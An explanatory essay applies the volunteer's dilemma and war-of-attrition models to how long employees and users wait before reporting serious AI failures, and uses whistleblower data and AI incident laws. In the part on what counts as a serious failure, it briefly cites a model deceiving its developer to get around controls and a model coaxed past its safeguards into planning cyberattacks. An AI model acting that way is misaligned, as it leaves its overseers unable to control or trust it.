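# Who reports a serious AI failure, and how soon: the incentives of users and employees when reporting is costly

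## The reporting problem: one report helps everyone, one person pays

Reporting an AI failure means telling someone who can act on it (a manager, a company's safety team, a regulator, a journalist) that an AI system, or the company behind it, has gone dangerously wrong. Often several people know of the same failure and any of them could report it. One report may be enough, but whoever makes it bears the negative consequences alone. Game theorists have studied this kind of situation, called the volunteer's dilemma, since the 1980s, and psychologists have studied a similar problem, the reluctance of bystanders to help when others could. Both lines of research bear on whether a failure comes to light faster or slower when more people know about it, and how much anonymity, legal protection and rewards can shorten the wait.

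### Serious failures and the people who see them

"Serious AI failure" here covers a dangerous malfunction, a security breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and a concealed safety lapse, such as a bad test result that a company hides. The legal definitions are mostly narrower. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), counts a malfunction as a "serious incident" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of the most compute-intensive models and uses the term "critical safety incident". Tampering with weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model qualifies only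 if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, qualifies if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and this is the only item on the California list that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

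A report may do the most good before a concealed lapse has hurt anyone. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls a case that could lead to harm an AI hazard, and one that has led to actual harm an AI incident. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical hazard in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A routine internal test shows that a new model can be coaxed past its safeguards into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. In a hurry to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it publicly misstates the test results. It is unclear whether the company has broken any law. The case still counts as a serious failure here because the people who know about it could prevent the harm.

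An observer is anyone who knows of the failure and could report it: an employee, a contractor, a user or an outside researcher. A hidden test result may have half a dozen observers, all inside the company, while thousands of customers may run into a malfunction in a released product. Insiders therefore matter most when the failure is hidden. The thirteen current and former employees of AI companies who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described themselves as among the few people able to hold those companies to account. Other industries show a similar pattern. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault.

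### What a report costs the person who makes it

An employee who reports a failure risks losing their job. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57–67% of whistleblowers met with retaliation, meaning punishment by the organisation or people they had reported (the range allows for cases with missing information). Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of them, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. Reporting had little or no effect on the careers of 23–40% and a positive effect on the careers of 17–30%. These are famous cases, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary ones. Retaliation can also take forms that don't show up in a count of dismissals. One insider at an AI company told the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports such people, that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" (AIWI, *Call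 on AI Companies*).

An employee's equity can be worth more than their salary. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, over several years, and an employee who leaves or loses the job generally forfeits any unvested shares. Vested shares have sometimes been at risk too. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, one departing OpenAI researcher risked a stake of nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

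Legal exposure comes mainly from confidentiality agreements. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can deter genuine whistleblowers even though the company might well lose. Protection against retaliation also has gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report dangers that no law yet forbids. SB 53 added protection for reports of catastrophic risk, but only for employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, contractors and outside evaluators remain unprotected, although AI companies use them for much of their safety testing.

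Reporting can also hurt a person's standing among colleagues, because the AI industry is small and people in it know one another. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both partners in a couple often work in the industry, so one person's report can endanger two careers. Some form of social pressure discouraged reporting in 47–77% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied.

A user has much less to lose, but also less information. The most obvious burden is the effort of filing a report. California's public reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. A customer could supply the date and description, but would need legal knowledge to explain why the incident qualifies and inside knowledge to say whether it arose from internal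 use. A user may also lose their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described companies that suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal, under terms of service that forbade most probing for sensitive flaws. Someone who comes across a failure in ordinary use probably faces less of this risk than a researcher who searches for one.

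Doubt that anyone will read a report also discourages reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that the chance of any response to a disclosure varied dramatically from company to company. California law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. This doubt lowers the expected benefit of a report, while the effort and risk stay the same. An observer who thinks a report has a one-half chance of being read can expect, on average, twice the effort and risk for each report that works. Employees have the same worry, and in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, a lack of trust that anything would follow counted against reporting.

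### Why silence can be rational

In economics, a public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Street lighting is the usual example. A report of a serious failure is a public good for the people who observed the failure, because once it leads to a repair, those who kept quiet benefit as much as the person who reported it. Observers free-ride when they stay silent in the hope that someone else will report.

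A numerical example, used throughout, shows how this works on people who sincerely want the failure fixed. Each observer loses 1 unit for every day the failure goes unreported. This is the observer's private loss from delay (unease, extra work, a share of the danger), written *w*. Anyone who reports the failure loses 40 units, the private cost of reporting, written *c*. The first report immediately ends the daily loss for everyone, and all the observers know these figures. The unit is arbitrary, but the ratio matters because it means that reporting is as bad for the reporter as 40 days of living with the failure.

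An observer loses 40 units if she reports a failure and one unit for each day it continues. If she knows that she is the only observer, and the failure would otherwise last more than 40 days, she does best to report it today, since each day of waiting adds a unit of loss without reducing the 40. If a colleague also knows, and she expects the colleague to report in ten days, she loses 10 units by staying silent instead of 40 by reporting. She wants the failure fixed just as much as before, but she now does better by 30 units if she stays silent, and the colleague can reason the same way about her.

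Waiting is a waste for the observers as a group. Suppose that there are five of them and that one will report eventually. That person will lose 40 units no matter when they report, so a ten-day delay leaves the group 50 units worse off and saves it nothing. The delay can only change who bears the 40-unit loss. The loss to society may be far larger than 50 units, but it counts here only to the extent that the observers care about it.

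At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker appeared to have some moral motive. Whether such a motive removes the temptation to wait for someone else to report depends on what the motive is. Concern for the people at risk raises an observer's private loss from delay. If she loses 4 units a day instead of 1, she will tolerate ten days of silence from others, instead of forty, before reporting becomes the better choice for her. But a colleague's report would relieve her concern as well as her own would, so she is still tempted to wait, though less. Only her own report can satisfy a sense of personal duty. If fulfilling that duty is worth more to her than the 40 units she would lose by reporting, she will report at once, whatever she expects others to do.

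### The vocabulary of the waiting game

The volunteer's dilemma is the simplest model of the problem. Each player decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at some loss to themselves, and everyone benefits if at least one player does. The standard example is a power cut on a street where the electricity company will send a crew as soon as one household calls. Every household would rather someone else called, and if they all wait for another to do it, no crew comes.

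That version has a single moment of decision. In the war of attrition, players can delay the decision, but they lose more the longer they wait. The households sit in the dark while the food in their freezers thaws, each listening for a sign that a neighbour has rung. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the original model in 1974 for two animals that want the same object. The one willing to hold out longer gets it, and both lose something by waiting. Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, extended the model to any number of players and a contest that stops when one of them volunteers. They use an example from Richard Dawkins, in which emperor penguins hesitate at the water's edge because a seal may be waiting below, and the first to dive would show the others whether it is safe. Observers of an AI failure have a similar reason to hold out, since whoever reports it loses 40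 units and the others avoid that loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an example, because no driver does better on the left while everyone else drives on the right. With two neighbours in a power cut, "Anna rings and Ben waits" can be an equilibrium, and so can the reverse, but they can't tell from the situation which of the two they are in. Theorists therefore often look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players follow the same strategy.

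Shapira and Eshel show that in the waiting game, no fixed plan is stable if every player follows it. If everyone plans to wait forever, any one player does better to report. If everyone plans to report at once, any one player does better to hold back and leave it to the others. If everyone plans to report on the same later date, each would gain by waiting slightly longer. That leaves a mixed strategy, in which each player picks the date of the report at random, with set probabilities. Few people make such a decision by tossing a coin, but the randomness can be read as representing what observers cannot predict about one another.

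The hazard rate is the chance that the first report arrives on a given day if none has arrived earlier. If the rate stays at 5% a day, the first report takes 20 days on average.

### Three delays

Before a failure ends, someone has to notice it, someone who has noticed has to report it, and the recipient has to act. Most of the models cover only the wait between noticing and reporting. The numerical example above assumes that all the observers already know about the failure and that the recipient acts immediately. "Expected delay" means the average time from when the observers know until the first report.

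Records tend not to separate these periods. Beri and Baker give the duration of 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, and the median was 3 years. In the whole sample, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report, internally or externally, within a year of discovering the problem. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that much of the duration of a typical case fell either before the whistleblower discovered the wrongdoing or after the first report. Whistleblowers spent some of the time after the first report trying again. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with more than 80% of the last ones. The interval from discovery to first report also covers only the eventual whistleblower's delay. A colleague may have known for years without reporting, and those years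 are part of the delay that the models describe.

Legal deadlines have the same problem. California law gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definitions do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's discovery. If an engineer notices the incident and tells no one, the 15 days may not have begun.

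### What theory, experiments and records can each show

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises two predictions of the volunteer's dilemma. As a group grows, each member becomes less likely to contribute, and the chance that anybody contributes also falls. The paper adds that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second. This matters because a single report can bring a failure to light, and a group of hesitant people may still produce one quickly.

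Experiments can settle such points because the researcher can change the number of players or the cost while holding the other fixed. They are less realistic, though, because participants give up only a few dollars, far less than an engineer who risks a career and a block of shares.

Records of real whistleblowers describe decisions made under real stakes, but the sample is biased. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their records contain only people who reported and succeeded, since failures that nobody reported rarely become public. They tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent. Estimating a hazard rate would require knowing how many people saw each failure and for how long, and including the failures that never became public.

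## The waiting game when everyone's costs are known

In the simplest version of the volunteer's dilemma, each observer has one chance to report. One report is enough to give every observer a benefit *b*, which is larger than the cost *c* to each person who reports. For example, a company will release a dangerously flawed model tomorrow morning, and several employees must each decide tonight, alone, whether to alert the regulator. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) was the first paper to formulate this game.

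A player's better choice in this game depends on what the others do, unlike in other social traps such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish choice leaves a player better off whatever the other player does.

Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a lecture course on applied game theory, derives the symmetric equilibrium for witnesses to a crime. A witness will choose at random only if both choices are equally good for her, since otherwise she would simply take the better one. Reporting gives her *b* minus *c* for certain. Silence gives her *b*, unless all the others stay silent too, in which case she gets nothing. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is exactly c/b. If there are *n* observers and each stays silent with the same probability, that probability multiplied by itself n − 1 times must equal c/b. This gives:

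Chance that one observer stays silent = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Chance that nobody reports = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

In the running example, reporting costs 40 units. Suppose the failure will last 200 days if nobody reports it, so that the benefit of a report is 200 units and c/b is 0.2. With two observers, each stays silent with probability 20%, and the chance of no report is 4%. With five, each stays silent with probability 67%, and the chance of no report is 13.4%. With fifty, the figures are 97% and 19.4%. The chance of no report stays below 20% however many observers there are, because for any one observer, the chance that all the others stay silent is 20%, and that observer might still report.

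In this game, a lone observer would certainly report, and each additional observer makes it less likely that anyone does. The average number of reports is between 1.6 and 1.7 in all three groups. But each person in the pair usually reports, while each person in the group of fifty probably won't, and it is more common for the whole group of fifty to stay silent.

The observers don't benefit from the presence of others either. Each is indifferent between her two choices, and reporting gives her 160 units, so she can expect 160 units whatever the size of the group. Diekmann pointed out that an observer who ignores the others and always reports gets just as much.

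People who see a failure usually have more than one night to decide whether to report it. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, separates games in which players can observe one another's behaviour from games in which they can't. If they can, each player must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first. This waiting game therefore applies when observers would notice a colleague's report, for instance because the company withdrew the model. If reports are secret and nothing visible follows, their situation is closer to the one-night game.

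### Deriving the delay

On any day of the waiting game, an observer can report or wait one more day. Waiting costs her *w*, which is 1 unit in the running example, and saves her *c*, or 40 units, if someone else reports in the meantime. Call each observer's hazard rate *h*. She has n − 1 colleagues, so the chance that one of them reports within the day is about (n − 1)h, and the average saving from waiting is (n − 1)hc. (The approximation becomes exact if she can reconsider at every moment instead of once a day.) She will choose her date at random only if the loss from waiting equals the average saving:

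w = (n − 1)hc, and therefore h = w/((n − 1)c)

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the rate for two players in this way. Shapira and Eshel obtained a rate of the same form for any number of players, in a version where the stakes are chances of survival. Since any of the *n* observers may be the first to report, the hazard rate for the whole group is *n* times *h*, and the average wait is 1 divided by that:

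Expected delay = (n − 1)c/(nw)

| Observers | Each observer's chance of reporting per day | Chance per day of a first report | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports at once | Reports at once | None |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5% | 20 days |
| 5 | 0.63% | 3.1% | 32 days |
| 50 | 0.05% | 2.6% | 39.2 days |

The first row assumes that the failure would otherwise last more than 40 days. The expected delay is at most *c* divided by *w*, which is 40 days, however many observers there are.

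Individual cases can take much longer than the average. While nobody has reported, the chance of a report on any given day doesn't rise over time, because an observer can't recover the days already lost and so faces the same choice on day 50 as on day 1. With five observers, half of the first reports come within 22 days, but in about 15% of cases nobody has reported after 60 days, and in 6% nobody has after 90.

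### Why the second observer does most of the harm

A lone observer has nobody to wait for. A second observer creates a reason to wait and adds 20 days to the expected delay, while the next 48 together add only 19.2 days. To be willing to wait, an observer needs a 2.5% daily chance that someone else will report, whether she has one colleague or forty-nine. The group's hazard rate is this 2.5% plus her own rate. In a pair, her own rate is also 2.5%, which doubles the total. Each observer's rate falls as the group grows, and in a group of fifty it is one forty-ninth of the others' combined rate, so it adds little to the total.

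Having more people to share the burden of reporting does not reduce each observer's average loss. In a group of five, each has a one-in-five chance of being the person who loses 40 units by reporting, an average loss of 8, and she loses another 32 on average from the delay. In a pair, the two losses are 20 and 20, and in a group of fifty they are 0.8 and 39.2. The total is always 40, which is what she would lose by reporting on the first day. The two must match if every date is equally good for her. People outside the group fare worse as it grows, because the delay gets longer and the harm to them depends only on the delay.

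Shapira and Eshel found that the players' expected losses stay the same even if some of them drop out. If one of five observers leaves the company, the remaining four each report at a daily rate of 0.83% instead of 0.63%, and each still expects to lose 40 units from that day on. If only one is left, she reports at once. This assumes that the others notice each departure, which may be unrealistic when the observers don't know who else has seen the failure.

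### When waiting costs little

The expected delay depends on the ratio of *c* to *w*. If the daily loss *w* falls from 1 unit to 0.01, it takes an average of 3,200 days, or almost nine years, for one of five observers to report. As *w* approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

This matters most for users. Someone who finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can switch to another product, and the fault then does her almost no harm, apart from any concern she feels for the people who still use it. Filling in a form may cost her only 0.4 units, a hundredth of the employee's cost. But if her daily loss is 0.01 units, the ratio of reporting cost to daily loss is still 40, and she will wait as long as the employee. If her daily loss is zero, she never reports, even if she is the only person who knows.

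The formula also assumes that the cost of reporting stays constant. Shapira and Eshel allow it to change, and show that nobody volunteers while the cost is falling fast enough relative to the loss from waiting. An employee's cost may fall, for example, on the day a block of shares vests. Suppose reporting would cost her 40 units today but only 10 in 20 days. If she waits, she loses 20 units from the delay and 10 from reporting, or 30 in all, so she does better to wait even if nobody else knows about the failure.

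### Equilibria in which one person reports at once

In the equilibrium described so far, all the observers behave alike. In other equilibria, such as "Anna rings and Ben waits" in the power cut, everyone expects one particular person to act. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that the waiting game has an equilibrium of this kind for each player. With two employees, Anna and Ben, either can be the one who reports immediately while the other stays silent, so there is no delay.

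Many other equilibria lie between these and the symmetric one. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out every equilibrium of the two-player game. Mixed equilibria are most likely to exist when the game has no end date or the players are alike. There is then a range of them, and in each, at most one player has some chance of acting right at the start. For example, Anna might report on the first day with a probability of one half and, if she doesn't, she and Ben might then each report at the daily rate of 2.5%. The expected delay would be 10 days instead of 20. Anna would still expect to lose 40 units, but Ben would expect to lose only 20.

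With so many equilibria, we can't predict from the mathematics alone who will report. Bilodeau and Slivinski propose an answer that relies on an end date. Suppose that the failure will end on day 200, when the company retires the model, and that reporting would cost Anna 10 units and Ben 40. Ben would never report after day 160, because a report would then save him less than 40 units. Anna would report as late as day 190. So if nobody has reported by day 160, Anna knows that Ben never will, and she reports at once.

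Between days 120 and 160, Ben knows that Anna will report by day 160, so he would lose less than 40 units by waiting for her, and he stays silent. Anna can work this out. She gains nothing by waiting until day 160 to make a report she will have to make anyway, so if no one has reported by day 120, she reports then. The same reasoning rules out a report by Ben between days 80 and 120, then between days 40 and 80, and finally before day 40, so Anna reports on the first day.

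The person who reports is generally the one for whom reporting would stay worthwhile the longest. Other things being equal, this is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will live with the problem the longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski remark that professors close to retirement are less likely to volunteer to chair a department. Similarly, an engineer who leaves the company next month would gain little from a repair, though she might also lose less by reporting.

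The argument works however distant the end date is, and Bilodeau and Slivinski take this as a reason to expect the same outcome in a game without one. But it requires a lot of the observers, since each must know the others' costs and the end date, and must trust the others to follow every step of the reasoning. It also fails if the observers are tied. If reporting costs Anna and Ben 40 units each, both stop being willing to report on day 160, so neither can count on being the last one willing. Under Hendricks and colleagues' conditions, the random equilibrium still exists in that case, with each reporting at a rate of 2.5% a day until day 160.

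It doesn't matter which colleague an observer would most like to see report, as long as she prefers a report by any of them to making one herself. But she may prefer to report herself. An engineer who fears that a colleague will go to the press may hurry to report internally first, and then neither of them is waiting for the other.

### Naming a responsible reporter

If everyone knows that one person, say Anna, is responsible for reporting, the group can move from the random equilibrium to one without delay. Anna's colleagues stay silent because they expect her to report, and she reports because she knows they won't. The arrangement holds without a reward or a penalty. With five observers who would each lose 40 units by reporting, it cuts the expected delay from 32 days to none and the group's expected total loss from 200 units to 40. Anna is no worse off on average, since she would also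 have expected to lose 40 units in the waiting game. If some observers would lose less than others by reporting, it makes sense to name the one who would lose least.

Diekmann concluded that the one-shot game has a definite rational solution only if the players can talk freely beforehand. Observers who can talk can agree on who will report, or draw lots. Employees who have each promised to keep a test result secret may not know who else has seen it. In that case an outside party, such as the company or a regulator, would have to choose who reports in advance.

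The arrangement depends on what Anna believes about her colleagues. If she thinks Ben will lose patience after ten days, she is better off waiting for him. The arrangement also leaves the group dependent on her to report. She may never see the failure, or the company may threaten her with a loss so large that she would rather live with the failure than report it. Her colleagues may then assume she has reported it and do nothing.

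Appointing a deputy to step in after a week could address this problem, but it would also give Anna a reason to wait, because she loses 7 units by leaving the report to the deputy instead of 40 by making it herself. In the model, a reporter with a deputy will do her job only if she would lose at least 33 more units by neglecting it, through a penalty or her own sense of duty. Without that added loss, naming one person to report works only if there is no deputy.

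### The paradox of unequal costs

When costs differ, the random equilibrium strangely makes the person with the higher cost more likely to report first. Suppose again that reporting costs Anna 10 units and Ben 40, that each loses 1 unit a day, and that the failure has no end date. Waiting a day costs Anna 1 unit and may save her 10, so she is willing to wait only if Ben reports at a rate of at least 10% a day. Ben may save 40 units by waiting, so he needs a rate of only 2.5% from Anna. In equilibrium, Ben reports at 10% a day and Anna at 2.5%, so Ben makes the first report in 80% of cases. The expected delay before the first report is 8 days.

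Each person's reporting rate depends on the other person's cost, because it has to leave the other indifferent between reporting and waiting. If both costs start at 40 units and Anna's falls to 10, Ben's rate rises from 2.5% to 10% and Anna's stays the same.

In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), Diekmann derived the same result for the one-shot game and called it "very paradoxical". He imagines three bystanders at a lake where someone is drowning. Only one bystander can swim, but in the mixed equilibrium the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

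In larger groups this equilibrium may not exist. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues show in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that all the players in the one-shot game can randomise only if their costs are similar enough. The waiting game has a similar limit. Suppose a third observer, Cara, has a cost of 40 units, like Ben. For Anna to be indifferent between reporting and waiting, Ben and Cara must together report at a rate of 10% a day, so at least one of them must report at 5% or more. The other then does best to stay silent, because the daily chance that someone else will report is above the 2.5% that would make them indifferent.

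We have good reasons to expect Anna to report at once instead. Diekmann cites the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who must coordinate without talking look for a solution that stands out. Here, Anna reporting stands out because her cost of reporting is the lowest. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria gives another reason. One of its tests is how much each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone.

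In the one-shot game with a benefit of 200 units, if Anna is supposed to report, she would lose 190 units by failing to, and Ben would lose 40 by reporting needlessly. The product of these losses is 7,600. If Ben is supposed to report, he would lose 160 by failing to, and Anna would lose 10 by reporting needlessly, for a product of 1,600. Under the theory, the arrangement with the larger product, here the one in which Anna reports, is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do. Kawagoe and colleagues prove that the safer arrangement is the one in which the low-cost player volunteers, whenever that player also has the higher ratio of benefit to cost.

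Slight doubts about the other player can lead to the same outcome in the waiting game. Levin considers two players who each have a small chance of being someone who will never give in. If this chance is 1% for both Anna and Ben, his formula implies that Anna reports on the first day with a probability of about 97%. The longer the silence lasts, the more each suspects that the other will never report. Because Ben's rate is higher, Anna would become suspicious of his silence long before he became suspicious of hers. She would then have no reason to go on waiting, so she does better to report at the outset.

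Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, gets similar results from several small changes to the game, including a distant time limit, and concludes that the war of attrition can't explain delay by itself. He adds that the weaker player gives in instantly only if the changes are very small, and that players who are nearly equal still hold out against each other. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, also question the usual focus on mixed equilibria, for games in which the players' losses fluctuate as they wait and one player has more to lose by giving in. The delays of 20 and 32 days are therefore most plausible for observers who are much alike, or who can't tell how they differ. If everyone can see that one person has far less to lose, the model gives little reason to expect any delay.

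### Could people be playing such a strategy?

Even among identical observers, if everyone else reports at a rate of 2.5% a day, an observer does equally well by reporting on any date or never reporting, so she has no reason to match that rate. Shapira and Eshel call this a weak equilibrium, but show that it is evolutionarily stable when the costs are constant, meaning that a few individuals who behave differently will do worse on average than the rest of a large population. The others gain by holding back when some volunteer too readily, and by volunteering more when some are too reluctant. This could explain how animals that often face the same danger come to act at the right rate. But an engineer may see only one serious AI failure in her career, so she has little chance to learn the rate by trial and error.

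The same pattern of delays could arise without anyone choosing at random, if some people would wait a week and others several months, in the right proportions, and nobody knew anyone else's limit. Diekmann similarly argues that in the one-shot game, the proportion who volunteer should follow the formula however each person decides, so an experiment can refute the formula. In his two-person experiments, the players with lower costs volunteered more often, which contradicts the paradox.

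The ceiling of 40 days holds only if the observers know how many of them there are. Suppose that two people know of a failure and each wrongly believes that fifty do. Each will have about a 0.05% chance of reporting on any given day, the rate that suits a group of fifty, and the first report will take 980 days on average instead of 20. Employees who overestimate how many colleagues have seen a test result could therefore wait for years. The opposite mistake does not harm the public. If fifty people know and each believes that only one other person does, the first report will arrive within a day on average.

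## Hidden costs, unequal observers and the need for corroboration

When observers have equal costs, two take 20 days on average to produce a report and fifty take almost 40. This result assumes that the observers know one another's costs, that they all learn of the failure at the same moment, and that one report is enough. If any of these assumptions fails, a large group can report sooner than a small one, and in some cases a group may never report.

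### When each observer knows only her own cost

An engineer can estimate what she would lose by reporting, but she can only guess what a colleague would lose. He may have savings, a job offer elsewhere, or shares about to vest. In Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff's 1984 model of this situation, what each person would lose by acting determines how long she waits, and the person who would lose least acts first.

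Suppose that each observer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 units, which keeps the average at 40, and that each loses 1 unit a day by waiting. In a pair, an observer with a cost of 20 units waits 3 days, one with a cost of 40 waits 15, and one with a cost of 60 waits 51. Each day that her colleague stays silent, an observer can rule out more of the low costs he might have had, so the chance that he will report the next day falls. She reports once that chance, multiplied by her own cost, has fallen to the 1 unit she loses by waiting another day.

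An outsider who doesn't know the observers' costs sees reports arrive at unpredictable times, much as if the observers had randomised. If the costs all lay between 39 and 41 units, five observers would take 31.5 days on average to report, compared with 32 days when their costs are identical and known.

When all the observers have the same beliefs about one another, the expected delay has the same form as in the basic model, with the lowest cost in the group in place of the common cost:

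Expected delay = (n − 1)/(nw) × average lowest cost among *n* observers

A larger group gives each member more people to wait for, but it is also more likely to include someone who would lose little.

| Observers | Known cost of 40 | Hidden costs, 0 to 80 | Hidden costs, 20 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | 20 days | 13.3 days | 16.7 days |
| 5 | 32 days | 10.7 days | 21.3 days |
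| 50 | 39.2 days | 1.5 days | 20.4 days |

If costs can be as low as zero, the delay is longest with two or three observers and then shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. If nobody's cost can be below 20 units, the delay settles near 20 days. Bliss and Nalebuff proved a limit of this kind for a version in which people discount the future. Li (2026) explains in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* that their delay disappears in a very large group only if the lowest possible cost is zero. A few of a chatbot's thousands of users may lose almost nothing by filing a complaint, but it is less likely that any of a dozen employees who have seen a secret test result could report it with so little loss.

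Each individual still waits longer in a larger group. An observer with a cost of 40 units waits 15 days in a pair and 62 days in a group of five. But she is less likely to be the one who reports as the group grows, and her expected loss falls from 30 units in a pair to 15.5 in a group of five and 1.6 in a group of fifty. In the basic model it stays at 40 for every group size. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, find a similar benefit when group members have hidden and varied preferences. The members' average welfare always rises with group size, even though the chance that somebody volunteers may rise over some range of sizes and fall over another. Weesie also found that this chance can rise with group size if the players are uncertain enough about one another.

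The delay is also useful because it selects the person with the lowest cost of reporting. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg describe delay as a coordination device in games of this type, since only the player with the lowest cost acts, whereas players who must all choose simultaneously may duplicate one another's effort. However, with costs from 0 to 80, five observers together lose 67 units on average, counting both the delay and the report. Choosing one of them at random in advance would reduce the average loss to 40, provided that even a person with a cost near 80 would rather report than live with the failure.

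### Who the others expect to report

In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, the observers all look alike to one another at the start. In a real company, colleagues know, for example, that one person is close to retirement and another has been complaining about safety for years. Li extends the model to people who differ in ways that everyone can see.

In his model each observer places a value *v* on having the failure reported, which only she knows, and reporting costs her *c*. She discounts the future at a rate *r* per day. The discount can represent impatience, or a daily chance that the damage will be done and a report will come too late. Reporting today gives her v − c. Waiting a day delays this net gain, which costs her r(v − c), but saves her *c* if someone else reports in the meantime. She is indifferent when the combined hazard rate of the other observers equals:

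r(v − c)/c

An observer waits if the others report at a rate above her threshold. With a reporting cost of 40, a value of 200 and a discount rate of 0.625% a day, a day's delay loses her 1 unit and her threshold is 2.5%, as in the running example. If her value is 360, the threshold is 5%. If her value is below the cost of 40, she never reports. Li assumes that each observer has some chance of having a value this low, and he needs this assumption to show that the game has only one equilibrium. Without it, there may also be equilibria in which one particular person always reports at once.

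Observers who differ may start to consider reporting at different times. Suppose the value Anna places on a report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400 units, Ben's anything from 0 to 200, and Cara's anything from 0 to 100, with the same costs and discount rate as before. Li's formulas then imply that Anna reports on the first day if her value is above 200, which has a probability of one half. If she doesn't, only she and Ben might report during the next 46 days. Cara stays silent however much she values a report, because the other two are likely enough to report soon. From day 46, she might report too. Anna and Ben then rely on her and slow down so much that the daily chance of a first report falls from 1.9% to 1.4%.

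How soon a person reports depends on what others believe about her as well as on what she wants. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same cost, patience and highest possible value, but Anna's value is more likely to be high. Ben expects her to report soon, so he waits longer. Anna then gains less by waiting, so she reports earlier than he would, even if they actually care equally. An engineer known for raising safety concerns may therefore bear the cost of reporting repeatedly, while equally worried colleagues leave it to her. Li adds that people may base such beliefs on someone's race, gender or age.

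Li also finds that, other things being equal, the person with the lower cost or less patience reports earlier, so the paradox of unequal costs disappears.

The number of observers may also matter little in the model. Li measures the share of a report's value that observers lose because the report comes late or never. If *r* is the daily chance that the damage will be done, this share is the probability that no report arrives in time. When each observer's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the share equals *c* divided by the highest maximum, whatever the group size. With a cost of 40 and a maximum of 200, it is 20%. A lone observer has a 20% chance of caring too little to report, and otherwise reports at once. With two observers, the chance that neither would ever report is only 4%, but delay accounts for the other 16 percentage points. With fifty, almost the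 whole 20% comes from delay. The extra observers make it nearly certain that someone is willing to report, but the delay while they wait for one another exactly cancels that gain.

For other distributions the balance isn't exact in small groups. Li gives two examples with three people, and in each he raises the maximum value that the third person could place on the good. If low values are more likely than high ones, this cuts the share lost from 57% to 54%. If high values are more likely, it raises the share lost from 18% to about 20%, because the others' extra delay outweighs the third person's contribution.

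In a very large group whose members have the same cost and discount rate, the share again tends to *c* divided by the highest possible value, whatever the shape of the distributions. People with moderate values wait longer as the group grows. Only those near the top report early, and there are just enough of them that each still has a reason to wait for the others. With a maximum of 200 units, the first report in a very large group arrives at a rate of 2.5% a day, or after 40 days on average. Recruiting more observers of the same kinds would not speed up the first report, but lowering the cost of reporting would, and so would adding people who might care far more than anyone already there.

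### People who cannot report, and people who would rather not know

Some observers can't report under any circumstances, perhaps because their work visa depends on the employer or because they are caring for a sick relative. Kambe's *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (2019) studies this problem in groups of any size. Everyone's values and ordinary costs are public, but each person may secretly be someone who will never act, as in Levin's two-player example.

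This limits how long an observer who can report will wait. If two observers each have a reporting cost of 40 units, a daily loss of 1 and a 10% chance of being unable to report, then in Kambe's equilibrium anyone who can report does so by day 92. In 1% of cases both are still silent after that, and neither will ever report.

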